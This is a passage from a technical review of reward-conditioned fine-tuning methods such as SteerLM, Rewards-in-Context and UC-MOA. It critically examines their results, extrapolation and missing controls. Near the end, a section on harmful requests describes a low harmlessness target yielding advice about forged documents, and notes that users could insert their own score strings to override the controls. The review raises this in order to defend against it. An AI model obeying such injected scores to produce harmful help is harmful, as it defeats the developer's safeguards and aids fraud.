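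All of these results come from a target reward of 5.0. Hu and colleagues note that most of their data lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but they found 5.0 a better choice. This target is above nearly all of the data, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the training objective doesn't constrain what happens there.

The good answers at 5.0 are weak evidence that the model read the score as a number. It may have learned that answers improve as the number rises and extended the pattern. But it may instead have learned a cruder rule, such as that a score without a minus sign goes with a decent answer and a large first digit with a very good one. Between −2.5 and 2.5, it could even have learned each of the 51 scores as a separate label, since there were roughly 2,000 examples of each.

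Results at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 4.0 would have helped to show whether quality kept rising beyond 2.5 or levelled off. Apart from the one question about time management, Hu and colleagues show no results for other scores. They also don't report the reward model's scores for the test answers, so readers can't compare the obtained reward with the target, even at 5.0.

### A score out of ten

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, combined a written score with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. It uses only which answer was preferred, not how good each one is, so it trains the model to avoid an answer scored 8 if the other scored 9.

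Zhang and colleagues turn each pair of answers into two training examples with different target scores in the prompt. If the answers have overall scores of 8 and 9 on a scale from 1 to 10, the answer with 9 is preferred when the target is 9, and the other is preferred when it is 8. These preferences follow from a new reward, −(g − r)², where g is the target and r is the answer's score. With a target of 8, the answer with 8 gets 0 and the answer with 9 gets −1. The reward penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short by the same amount.

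This pushes the model to learn the middle of the scale more than imitation does. The higher-scoring answer is always preferred when the target is 10, and the lower-scoring one when the target is 1. But when the target is 8, an answer that scored 8 is preferred to a 9 in one pair and to a 3 in another. A model that could only tell good answers from bad ones would get many of these pairs wrong. However, the target always equals the score of one of the two answers, so training doesn't teach the model to prefer the closer score when neither matches. For example, no pair shows that when the target is 5, an answer that scored 6 is better than one that scored 9.

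The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with scores from GPT-4, and several models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct had a win rate of 20.9% after correction for length. Ordinary DPO raised this to 21.5%, and DPO with scores in the prompt raised it to 31.2%. Relabelling only half of the original pairs kept the dataset at its original size and still gave 29.6%, so the extra examples explain little of the gain. For every model, the average score on six academic benchmarks differed by less than one point between DPO with scores in the prompt and ordinary DPO.

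These results all use a target of 10, as does the paper's proof that the method approaches the best possible model with enough data. Zhang and colleagues also tried two lower targets with the Qwen model.

| Model and target | Win rate corrected for length | Plain win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with scores, target 10 | 31.2% | 27.6% |
| Trained with scores, target 8 | 28.7% | 25.6% |
| Trained with scores, target 6 | 25.6% | 18.9% |
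| Trained with ordinary DPO, target 10 | 24.4% | 20.8% |

Answers got worse as the target fell. This is the best evidence among the early experiments that a model used a written score to do more than tell good from bad, since that distinction alone could not produce three different levels. The evidence is still weak, because three values fall in the right order by chance one time in six, and both columns rate the same answers, so they are not independent. The targets were also far apart and all in the upper half of the scale. And a win rate can't show whether a request for 6 produced answers that GPT-4 would score as 6, or only answers slightly worse than those for 8.

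In the last row, a control model that had never trained with target scores also improved when the prompt requested a 10, from 21.5% to 24.4%. So some of the benefit of a high target comes from asking for good work, but most of it required training.

### Newer experiments with other numbers

Recent work on reward conditioning outside language is a reason for caution about the untested parts of the scale. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) cites experiments in which models like the Decision Transformer relied too little on the target return, so their behaviour matched it poorly, even though these models don't have to read the target from digits.

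The closest recent evidence on language models involves numbers other than target rewards. In *e1* (2025), researchers trained reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, to adjust their effort to a number in the prompt. Across the test datasets, reasoning length and accuracy both increased overall with the number. The same happened when the researchers reworded the prompt to express effort as "points" for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. These results cover the whole scale of a written number, but much of the effect comes from the length of the reasoning. A model can follow an effort setting by reasoning for longer, but it has no similarly simple way to produce an answer with a helpfulness score of 2.0 instead of 3.0.

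In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a number between 0 and 1, called α, to set how cautious a model should be. α is the fraction of outcomes, counted from the worst, that training concentrates on. If the model writes 100 answers to a prompt and α is 0.1, the goal of training is to raise the average reward of the worst ten. A developer might choose a low α for medical advice and a higher one for creative writing.

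They compared writing α in the prompt with feeding it to a small network that adjusts some of the language model's parameters. The network gave more reliable control. The resulting model also responded to values of α between those used in training, and Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how badly it can do there. If training values are at most h apart and the model comes within ε of the best possible performance at each one, then its shortfall anywhere in the range is at most

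ε + 2Lh,

where L is a constant that limits how quickly performance can change with α. Halving the gap between training values halves the second term.

That guarantee suits a number that enters through a network, since a small change in α normally causes a small change in the parameters. It is harder to rely on for text. The strings 0.39 and 0.40 are close in value but differ in two digits, and the model may treat them quite differently. However, the main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters, which probably handles decimals poorly. A larger model might make better use of the prompt.

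A current model can probably learn to follow one written number over a range of values. The confidence targets of He and colleagues and the effort settings in e1 both support this. Both used reinforcement learning in which the reward depended on the number in the prompt, so a model that ignored the number lost reward. Supervised fine-tuning on relabelled answers puts much weaker pressure on a model to use the score, because the model can predict most of a recorded answer from the question and the preceding words, and the score improves the prediction only slightly. Poor results from relabelling could therefore be due more to the training method than to an inability to read the score.

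## Training experiments with several rewards in the prompt

When a prompt contains several rewards, researchers can change one number, keep the others fixed, and check whether only the corresponding quality of the answer changes. They can also request combinations that are hard to achieve, such as an answer that is both very harmless and very helpful.

### Whole-number scores

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, wrote seven scores into each prompt as ordinary text, such as "quality:6" and "humor:9". The scores were whole numbers from 0 to 9 for quality, humor, toxicity, creativity, violence, helpfulness and inappropriateness. People had rated about 49,000 conversations on these qualities. Dong and colleagues trained a model to predict the ratings, used it to score those conversations and another 349,000, and fine-tuned a 43-billion-parameter model with the scores in the prompt.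 They then had the fine-tuned model write new answers with a quality target of 9, and trained it on those answers with the predictor's scores.

The scores helped in a top-value test on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. A model trained on the human-rated conversations without scores reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total, and adding the human ratings to the prompts raised this to 96.2%. Length may explain part of the system's success. The final version's answers averaged 1,906 characters, compared with 1,193 for ChatGPT's, and GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers.

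Dong and colleagues also varied the toxicity number for 100 prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour. A separate classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Requested toxicity | Average classifier score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.086 |
| 6 | 0.096 |
| 9 | 0.104 |

The four results are in the right order, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But more than half of the increase came between 0 and 3, and even a request for maximum toxicity produced fairly mild text on average. The model clearly distinguished 0 from the other values, though the evidence that it distinguished 6 from 9 is much weaker.

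The effect of the humor score was less gradual. When asked for a joke, the model told one at a score of 9 but said it didn't know any at 6 or below. When asked for a good way to spend a day, it listed activities at low scores, added a quip about brushing your teeth at 6, and answered only "By spending it with you, of course!" at 9. If the helpfulness score was still at its usual 9, the humor score had overridden it.

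*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with scores from 0 to 4, tested two qualities that a program can measure. Raising the verbosity score lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters. Raising the complexity score increased the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1. Length may have been easier for the model to adjust, or the training answers may have varied more in length than in difficulty.

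SteerLM's training doesn't check whether the answers match the request. *HelpSteer2* (2024) acknowledges this and describes a revised method that samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model towards the probabilities that the conditioning formula implies for them. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports an outside reimplementation of the original method, in which the model drifted far from the fine-tuned model it started from and its text had very high perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns it very low probability. The reimplementation used different data and a different training schedule, so the original method may not have this problem. SteerLM's prompt format still serves as a baseline, for example in the 2026 experiments by Castillo and colleagues.

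### Rewarding the model for matching the number

Relabelling gives a model only a weak training signal to use a score. Guo, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of a stronger signal in *Controllable Preference Optimization*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on answers to prompts containing markers such as "Helpfulness: 5". They then trained it on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer depended on the marker.

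If the prompt sets a target c for some quality and an answer scores p on it, that quality contributes −λ|p − c| to the answer's value, where λ controls how much the target matters. A quality without a target contributes p. So with a helpfulness target of 3, an answer that scores 3 on helpfulness beats an otherwise equal answer that scores 5.

GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the resulting models from 1 to 10 at each of the five targets.

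| Training | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled answers only | 4.48 | 5.55 | 6.11 | 6.50 | 6.63 |
| Relabelled answers, then ordinary DPO | 6.46 | 6.53 | 6.51 | 6.81 | 6.83 |
| Relabelled answers, then preferences that depend on the target | 1.29 | 2.12 | 5.33 | 6.87 | 6.92 |

Relabelling alone taught the model the order of all five targets, but moved the rating by only about 2 points from the lowest target to the highest. Ordinary DPO, which always prefers the better answer, nearly erased the differences between targets. When the preferences depended on the target, the rating moved by more than 5 points. The number in the prompt was equally easy to read in all three cases, so the differences in controllability came from training. Testing only target 5 would have hidden nearly all of these differences, because the three models' ratings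 at that target are within 0.3 points of each other.

Even in the best case, the rating rises unevenly, by more than 3 points between targets 2 and 3 but barely at all between 4 and 5. For honesty, the ratings at the five targets were 5.36, 6.86, 6.32, 8.34 and 8.80, so a request for 3 produced answers rated less honest than a request for 2. The model could also have learned each target as a separate label, since there were only five and all were common in the data.

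These tests set one target at a time. Setting one quality to 5 had large effects on the others.

| Marker in the prompt | Helpfulness | Honesty | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 |
| Honesty: 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 |
| Harmlessness: 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 |

Guo and colleagues report an overall average of 7.69, well above the 6.71 of the best competing method trained on the same data. This average combines the helpfulness result from the first row, the honesty result from the second and the harmlessness result from the third. No single row averages more than 6.72, so the method roughly ties with its best competitor unless somebody picks the right marker for each kind of question.

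One of their examples does combine three targets. Somebody asks how to hide money from the police. When helpfulness and honesty are set to 5, the model lists ways to do it. When harmlessness is also set to 5, the model advises against hiding money and suggests legal ways to protect savings, such as diversification and tax planning. The second answer is a sensible way to meet all three targets, but this is a single example, and all three numbers are at the top of the scale.

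### How Rewards-in-Context trains a model

Rewards-in-Context uses decimals instead of a few whole numbers and is designed to let one model serve many trade-offs between conflicting rewards. Yang and colleagues argue that SteerLM's small set of values may make it harder for a model to generalize to higher rewards. This remains a conjecture because none of their ablations (tests that remove or change one part of a method) varies the number of steps on the scale.

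The main experiment used a public dataset of 160,000 prompts and responses from conversations with an assistant. Separate reward models scored each response for harmlessness and helpfulness. The method rescaled these scores and rounded them to one decimal place before writing them into the prompt. For example, if the helpfulness scores had a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 3.0 would become (3.0 − 1.2)/2 = 0.9.

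Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, another open model with 7 billion parameters, for 20,000 steps of 8 examples each, or about one pass through the data.

The original data contains few answers that score well on both rewards, so the next step is to generate more. The method samples 20,000 training prompts at random and, for each one, sets every reward but one to the top of the scale and the remaining reward to a random value. One prompt might include 4.0 for harmlessness and −1.3 for helpfulness, and another 2.2 for harmlessness and 4.0 for helpfulness. The model answers these prompts, and the reward models score the answers.

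A filter then discards every answer that scores at or below a threshold on every reward. Each reward's threshold is its 0.7 quantile, the value that 70% of scores don't exceed, which is about 0.5 for standardized scores on a bell curve. An answer with 0.4 on both rewards is discarded, while one with 2.0 for helpfulness and −2.0 for harmlessness stays. If the two rewards were independent, the filter would remove 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of a sample with that distribution. The filter is meant to keep answers near any part of the Pareto front, including the ends, where one reward is high and the other may be very low.

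The surviving answers go back into training with the scores they actually earned. If the model was asked for 4.0 and −1.3 but obtained 1.5 and −0.4, the new example lists 1.5 and −0.4. Upside-down reinforcement learning relies on this correction, and the main experiment applied it twice. Training also includes some filtered examples from the original data to keep the model from drifting.

The model already reached a reasonable Pareto front without training on new answers, and two rounds of this training moved the front outwards. Most of the gain came from adding the new answers, while filtering them helped only a little and including the original examples made no clear difference.

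### From weights to targets

Yang and colleagues compared three rules for converting preference weights into targets. The drain prompt came from weights of 0.3 on harmlessness and 0.7 on helpfulness, with targets on a scale from −4 to 4. Each rule computes a position z between 0 and 1 for each reward, which on this scale gives a target of −4 + 8z.

The linear rule uses the weight itself as the position, z = w, which gives targets of −1.6 and 1.6.

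Yang and colleagues derive their alternatives from an optimization problem. They assume that the rewards a model can reach, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, satisfy

z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ ≤ 1,

where p describes the shape of the trade-off, and they look for the point with the highest weighted sum. With p = 2 the limit is a quarter circle, and the best point lies in the direction of the weights, at z = w/√(w₁² + w₂²). For weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the square root is about 0.76, the positions are 0.39 and 0.92, and the targets are about −0.8 and 3.4.

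As p grows, the quarter circle bulges out towards a square, and at p = ∞ the model could supposedly reach the top on both rewards at once. The best point is then the corner of the square whatever the weights are, which would make the weights useless. Yang and colleagues therefore adjust the solution so that it depends on them again. With N rewards, their default is

z = min(1, Nw).

This gives the drain prompt's targets of 0.8 and 4.0. The optimization problem inspired this rule, but its dependence on the weights is a practical choice.

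| Weights for harmlessness and helpfulness | Linear targets | Targets with p = 2 | Default targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 and 1.0 | −4.0 and 4.0 | −4.0 and 4.0 | −4.0 and 4.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | −1.6 and 1.6 | −0.8 and 3.4 | 0.8 and 4.0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.0 and 0.0 | 1.7 and 1.7 | 4.0 and 4.0 |

The linear rule assumes that someone who cares equally about both rewards wants an average answer. In the experiments, it produced a worse Pareto front than the other two rules on both the assistant task and a summarization task.

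The better front under the default rule is evidence that the model responded to the overall level of the numbers as well as the gap between them. With two rewards, the linear and default rules always leave the same gap between the targets, but the default rule raises both numbers by the same amount. In the second row, for example, both gaps are 3.2. A model that responded only to which number was larger, or by how much, would do equally well under both rules. A fairly crude sensitivity to level would be enough to explain the difference, since at equal weights the default rule raises both targets from 0.0 to 4.0.

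Every rule in the table also converts a helpfulness weight of 0 into a request for a helpfulness reward of −4.0, even though a user who gives helpfulness no weight is indifferent to it. This makes sense only if lowering helpfulness increases harmlessness.

### Fronts and costs

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 prompts from each task's test set. The assistant task paired helpfulness with harmlessness and, separately, with humor. The summarization task used Reddit posts and paired faithfulness to the post with each of two models of human preference. For each setting of the weights, they averaged the obtained rewards over the test prompts and plotted the averages as one point. A method does better if its points lie further out, toward higher values of both rewards.

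Multi-objective RLHF, one of the two main baselines, trains a separate model for each setting of the weights by reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards. Because this takes a lot of compute, it was run at only five settings. Rewarded Soups, the other baseline, trains one model per reward and averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights. Rewards-in-Context achieved better trade-offs between the rewards than both baselines on all four pairs of rewards. In a comparison on one pair from each task, it also beat MODPO, a multi-objective version of DPO.

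Rewards-in-Context had an especially large advantage in summarization, but the numbers in the prompt may not fully explain it. Llama-2 was already good at writing faithful summaries before any fine-tuning. Both baselines began with supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers, which made the summaries less faithful, and reinforcement learning didn't restore the lost faithfulness. Rewards-in-Context started from the original model. Yang and colleagues suggest that conditioning on the scores let it recover the original model's strengths, but a fairer comparison would start every method from the same model.

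The same reward models scored the training data and the test answers, so the fronts measure success by those models' scores. People might rank the answers differently.

With three rewards (harmlessness, helpfulness and humor) and equal weights, the default rule sets the requested value of each to 4.0. RLHF on any single reward did well on that reward and worse on the others, while Rewards-in-Context gave the most balanced result of the methods that combined all three. It also came closer to the Pareto front than Rewarded Soups when the weights varied. With 81 possible values for each reward, there are 531,441 possible combinations, more than three times the number of original training examples. The model must therefore have applied what it learned about a value in some combinations to others, even if it learned each value only as a label.

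Smaller models with 1 and 3 billion parameters also traded harmlessness against helpfulness, though generally with lower rewards. That test used weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, so the only targets were −4.0 and 4.0, and a model could pass it by responding only to the minus sign.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned an image generator with scores for how beautiful its images were and how well they compressed. Giving more weight to beauty made the images more detailed and the files larger.

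The savings in compute are large.

| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF, five models | 1,477.1 |
| Rewarded Soups, two models | 622.7 |
| Rewards-in-Context, original data only | 54.0 |
| Rewards-in-Context, one round of new data | 103.6 |
| Rewards-in-Context, two rounds of new data | 153.2 |

The full Rewards-in-Context method took 10.4% as much time as multi-objective RLHF, which trained five models, one for each trade-off between rewards. The saving depends on how many trade-offs a developer wants to offer. One of the RLHF models took about 295 hours, so Rewards-in-Context saves only about half the time for a single fixed trade-off. For eleven trade-offs, it would need less than 5% of the time. Later systems have reported better results than Rewards-in-Context, but that doesn't change how much time it saves compared with training separate RLHF models.

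### What a target of 4.0 does

To keep a few extreme scores from setting the range of the scale, Yang and colleagues drew 50,000 random numbers from a bell curve and used the largest and smallest, which are usually around 4 and −4. The default rule puts at least one 4.0 in every prompt, but if the real scores also followed a bell curve, only about five of the 160,000 original answers would score 4.0 or more on a given reward. Their plot of the data suggests even fewer, since it shows harmlessness only up to somewhere above 2 and helpfulness only up to about 3.

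Good results at 4.0 could mean that the model extrapolates, or that its response saturates, so that 4.0 has about the same effect as 2.0 or 3.0. The model distinguishes 4.0 from lower scores near the top of the scale only if it extrapolates.

Yang and colleagues trained further models with a single reward in the prompt and plotted the rewards obtained against the target rewards. Both harmlessness and helpfulness rose with the target. Because this experiment varies the target across the scale, it is better evidence about the middle than experiments that request only the top. Yang and colleagues also see potential for extrapolation in these results. However, the plots end at a target of about 2 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, short of the 4.0 that the default rule requires.

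Other results favour saturation. The fronts for p = 2 and the default rule were very similar, although at equal weights p = 2 sets both requested rewards to 1.7 and the default sets both to 4.0. If the model had responded strongly to the extra 2.3 standard deviations, the default front should have bulged out further in the middle. The higher request had little effect, but this may be because the model had already reached the limit of what any answer can achieve on both rewards at once.

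The obtained rewards also fell far short of the targets. On the plot for harmlessness and helpfulness, no method's average is much above 1.5 on either reward. For one of the summarization pairs, neither reward's average is much above 0.5, even though every Rewards-in-Context prompt for that pair included a target of 4.0. Some shortfall is inevitable, since a reward of 4.0 may be impossible for many prompts, but developers can't assume that a response will earn the reward they specify.

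When all the weight is on helpfulness, the prompt sets a harmlessness target of −4.0, but average harmlessness in the plot never falls much below 0. In the single-reward experiment, low targets brought harmlessness well below 0. If both plots use the same scale, the harmlessness target had much less effect when the prompt also contained a helpfulness target of 4.0. The extra rounds of training can't fully explain this, because the average also stayed near or above 0 without them.

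A good front can hide this, because it depends only on which obtained rewards the method reaches, and a method can reach excellent ones without matching any target. The front also covers only a small part of what users could request. With weights in steps of 0.1, the default rule produces eleven pairs of targets:

| Harmlessness weight | Harmlessness target | Helpfulness target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −4.0 | 4.0 |
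| 0.1 | −2.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | 4.0 | −2.4 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |

One number is always 4.0, so the model only needs to find the other one and respond to its size. To test whether the model can aim for two values at once, a developer would have to request pairs such as 1.0 and 1.0, or −1.0 and 2.0, and compare each obtained reward with its target.

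### Rewards that rise together

Harmlessness and helpfulness often conflict, which encourages the model to use both numbers. Yang and colleagues also tried pairs of rewards that tend to rise together, and the method did not produce a clear Pareto front.

One pair consisted of two general reward models trained on very similar data. Their scores had a correlation of 0.60 on the assistant dataset. The other pair, used for Reddit summaries, measured length in characters and reading difficulty by school grade, and these two scores had a correlation of 0.35. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the correlation and mainly followed one reward while ignoring the other.

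This explanation makes sense for supervised fine-tuning. If two scores usually agree, the first already gives much of the information in the second, so learning to use the second hardly improves the model's predictions. The results for the two reward models are consistent with this. As the weights changed, one reward model's average score moved by about 0.8 and the other's by less than 0.2, although each target ranged from −4 to 4.

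This pair may also lack a front partly because its two reward models were trained on nearly the same data. Such models will often agree on the best answer, which leaves little to trade off.

The small effect of the weights on length and difficulty is harder to explain. The average of each moved by only about half a standard deviation across the full range of weights, although a writer can easily produce a long, simple summary or a short, difficult one. The training data should have contained many examples of both, because a correlation of 0.35 is fairly weak. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 39% of summaries would be above average on one measure and below average on the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

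The extreme targets may have contributed, because a summary that is 4 standard deviations above average in length and 2.4 below in difficulty is almost certainly missing from the data, even if milder mixtures are common. The summaries were also limited to 48 tokens, which restricted how much longer they could get. A test with targets such as 1.0 and −1.0, and no tight limit on length, would show more clearly whether the model can separate length from difficulty.

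In HelpSteer, separate scores for verbosity and complexity changed length and reading level, which suggests that a prompt can control both. Wang and colleagues used a model with 70 billion parameters and gave each score a descriptive name. But they reported the effect of each score only on its own measure, so their results don't show whether the larger model could change length without also changing reading level.

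The qualities people want in a response are often positively correlated. In the HelpSteer data, helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence. A model that doesn't distinguish between these qualities does little harm if a user wants all three, but failing to separate qualities does matter when a user wants an explanation that is expert-level but only two sentences long.

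### Requests for harmful answers

A model that follows harmlessness scores can also follow a low one, and Yang and colleagues warn that malicious users could set harmful targets. In their example, someone asks how to get a job as a bank teller under a fake identity. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model explains which forged documents to get. With equal weights, it gives ordinary advice about applying for a job, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it replies that it doesn't understand the question.

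The middle answer is a modest sign of integration, since it is safer than the first and more useful than the last. The last answer matches the prompt, because a weight of 0 on helpfulness becomes a target of −4.0.

Yang and colleagues recommend additional checks and filters. Dong and colleagues, whose toxicity score poses the same risk, propose giving most users control over only some of the scores. The developer would then have to remove any scores that users type into their messages, not just hide the controls, because the scores are ordinary text. Otherwise, anyone who knows the format could add a second harmlessness score to a question, and the model may follow that one.

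## Experiments comparing numbers with other ways to state a preference

Rewards-in-Context sometimes followed one of its two scores and neglected the other. If this happened because language models read digits badly, the same preference should work better in another form, such as a letter or a word. Several systems replaced the digits this way, while others kept them and changed the training. Most changed several things at once, so a better result isn't necessarily evidence against using numbers.

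### One label in place of two scores

UC-MOA, which was introduced with the objection that language models struggle with raw rewards, puts a single label in the prompt instead of two scores. Each label stands for a utility function, a formula that combines several rewards into one measure of how good a response is. One function might give helpfulness far more weight than harmlessness, and another might give credit for helpfulness only up to a decent level.

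Cheng and colleagues use ten of these functions, each a small neural network whose output rises whenever either reward rises. Training uses randomly drawn reward values and makes each function less like the one most similar to it. The functions therefore cover a range of possible preferences rather than those of particular users.

The method then labels every recorded response with the function that ranks it highest. The functions have different scales, so UC-MOA compares percentile ranks instead of raw outputs. In one example, an assistant's advice about merging onto a highway scored −0.85 for harmlessness and 0.63 for helpfulness. The third function ranked it at the 68th percentile of all responses, and the other nine ranked it between the 25th and the 57th, so the prompt for that response gets the third label, the letter c.

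After fine-tuning on the labelled examples, the model writes new answers. The method labels these the same way, discards those below certain thresholds and trains the model on the rest, much as Rewards-in-Context does.

A user still supplies preference weights. A linear formula turns them into target scores, the ten functions evaluate those scores, and the function with the largest output determines the label. UC-MOA compares raw outputs at this stage, so a function that generally produces large values could be chosen for many different weights.

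Unlike a pair of scores, the label indicates what kind of trade-off an answer makes, but not much about how good the answer is. An excellent answer and a terrible one can both get the letter c if the third function ranks each of them higher than the other functions do. A target of 4.0 in Rewards-in-Context also specifies quality. UC-MOA has to get quality from its filter, which may be why its fronts improved with each of the two rounds of new answers.

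### What UC-MOA achieved

Cheng and colleagues tested the system with Llama-2 7B on six pairs of rewards, three for an assistant and three for summaries of Reddit posts. It achieved better trade-offs between the two rewards than Rewarded Soups and Rewards-in-Context, although on some pairs it beat Rewards-in-Context over only parts of the range of trade-offs.

Another test used 100 random constraints, each requiring certain weighted sums of the rewards to exceed a threshold. For each constraint, the test scored each system at the setting most likely to satisfy it. The average probability of satisfying a constraint was 0.72 for UC-MOA, 0.67 for Rewarded Soups and 0.56 for Rewards-in-Context. Because the best setting is chosen after the results are known, the test measures the range of answers a system can produce, and a system could do well even if its labels had little to do with what users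 wanted.

A consistency check on harmlessness and humor is the experiment that comes closest to measuring controllability. Every prompt contained the label for the ninth function. All ten functions then scored the answers, and the scores were rescaled to make them comparable. The ninth function's average score was 0.68, and the other averages ranged from 0.49 to 0.58.

This result would occur if the model followed the label, but also if the ninth function gave high values to most answers, whatever the label. Repeating the check with the other nine labels would show which explanation is right. If the model follows the label, the highest average should move to whichever function is requested in the prompt. Cheng and colleagues report the check for only one label, and they report no similar check for Rewards-in-Context.

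UC-MOA was also cheaper to train.

| Method | GPU hours, assistant | GPU hours, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.5 | 15.9 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.3 | 5.7 |
| UC-MOA, recorded data only | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| UC-MOA, two rounds of new answers | 11.3 | 2.8 |

This difference more likely comes from the training schedule than from the label. Replacing two scores with a letter shortens each prompt by only a few tokens, and both methods fine-tune the same model with the same kind of loss. But UC-MOA's settings list 1,000 samples for generating new answers, while the original Rewards-in-Context used 20,000 prompts per round. If the baseline kept that number, generating and scoring its answers could account for much of the difference.

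### Other explanations for UC-MOA's lead

Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work on models' difficulty comparing 9.11 and 9.8 as evidence that models misread rewards. They don't test whether a model misreads the decimals in a Rewards-in-Context prompt.

The example also fits Rewards-in-Context prompts badly, because their scores always have one decimal place. A model that puts 9.11 above 9.8 has probably compared 11 with 8, an error that can happen only when one number has more decimal places than the other. Negative scores seem more likely to cause errors, since −1.3 is lower than −0.4 even though 1.3 is higher than 0.4.

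Part of UC-MOA's performance comes from its utility functions. In one ablation, Cheng and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the ten curved functions with weighted sums of the rewards. The Pareto fronts moved inwards on every task, which means the trade-offs between rewards got worse. Both versions used labels instead of scores, so the model's ability to read numbers can't explain the difference.

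UC-MOA also has far fewer conditions to learn. If the assistant dataset's 160,000 examples were spread evenly, each of UC-MOA's ten labels would get 16,000, while each of the 6,561 possible pairs of scores would get about 24. A model could memorize the ten labels. The fronts were slightly worse with five functions than with ten, and about the same with fifteen, so a good front apparently doesn't require fine distinctions between preferences.

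If a model does worse because each exact pair of scores is rare, that is some evidence that it reads numbers poorly, since a model that understood the order of the scores could learn about 0.8 from examples with 0.7 and 0.9. But using symbols isn't the only remedy. Rounding the scores to whole numbers would leave nine values per reward and 81 pairs, with about 2,000 examples each.

UC-MOA's labels may contain numerals. The paper's formula adds the function's index to the prompt, which would be a number such as 2, but its worked example uses the letter c. If a numeral works as well as a letter as a label, the system's success can't come from avoiding numerals.

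### The missing control

Two separate choices distinguish UC-MOA from Rewards-in-Context. One is what the prompt conveys, and the other is how the prompt writes it.

| What the prompt conveys | Written in numerals | Written in arbitrary symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each reward | Rewards-in-Context | First control |
| The utility function that favours the response most | Second control | UC-MOA with letters |

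Cheng and colleagues compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, so either choice could explain the difference.

The second control, replacing letters with numerals, would be easy to run but not very informative. The numerals would only be labels for the utility functions, so function 3 would be no closer to function 4 than to function 9. The control would only test whether the model can tell ten short strings apart, which it almost certainly can.

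The first control addresses the objection with a variant of the shuffled-label test that uses letters in place of shuffled numbers. Developers could sort each reward's scores into ten bins and train two models from the same starting point, on the same examples in the same order. They would label the bins 0 to 9 for one model and use ten letters in scrambled order for the other, so that k might stand for the lowest bin and c for the next. Everything else would stay the same, including the filter and the targets in the test.

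If the model given letters were easier to control, numerals would be a handicap. As with shuffled labels, better control with numerals would mean that their order helped, and a tie would mean that it contributed nothing. The comparison would be worth repeating with a tenth of the examples, since order should help more when data is scarce.

A third model should be given each bin's average score as a decimal, such as −1.3, because the objection to Rewards-in-Context concerns signed decimals, which are harder to read than single digits. Each version would also need several training runs, because chance differences between runs could easily be as large as the effect of the labels.

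These comparisons also need to keep the label in the same position. *MindFlow+* (2025), which trains a customer service agent for online shops, writes a reward score into its training examples and varies where the score goes. The agent did better when the score came between the situation and the agent's action than when it came before both. If an experiment changes the label's position along with its encoding, an effect of position can therefore look like an effect of encoding.

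Liu and colleagues compared writing a caution level in the prompt with feeding the same level to a small network. This came fairly close to isolating the effect of how the level was encoded, but the network also adjusted the language model's parameters, which a symbol in the prompt wouldn't do.

### The same digits with different training

Another way to test the objection is to leave the numbers in the prompt and train the model differently. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, do this with a method called MOC, short for multi-objective control. Its prompts look much like those of Rewards-in-Context, but the numbers are preference weights, and they come before the question:

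> R1 0.3 R2 0.7 How do I unblock a kitchen drain?

No formula converts the weights into target scores, so the model has to learn how a weight of 0.3 should affect its answer.

During training, the method draws a question and one of eleven pairs of weights, from 0.0 and 1.0 to 1.0 and 0.0. The model writes an answer, the reward models score it, and PPO adjusts the model to raise

c₁(p₁J₁ + p₂J₂) − c₂ max(0, E − 0.1).

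Here p₁ and p₂ are the weights in the prompt, and J₁ and J₂ are the usual RLHF objectives for the two rewards. E is the mean squared difference between the average rewards and the weights. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.7 and the average rewards are 0.9 and 1.1, then E is (0.36 + 0.16)/2 = 0.26 and the penalty is 0.16. If the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9, E is 0.04 and there is no penalty. The method recalculates c₁ and c₂ during training in search of a balance that improves both parts of the formula at once.

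Comparing a reward with a weight makes sense only if they share a scale, so MOC rescales each reward to (r − mean)/(2 × standard deviation) + 1. An average answer then has a reward of 1. A weight of 0.7 corresponds to a reward 0.6 standard deviations below average, and a weight of 0.3 to one 1.4 standard deviations below. Since no weight exceeds 1, the penalty never favours a reward above the running average, and the incentive to write good answers has to come from the first part of the formula.

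### Kendall's tau

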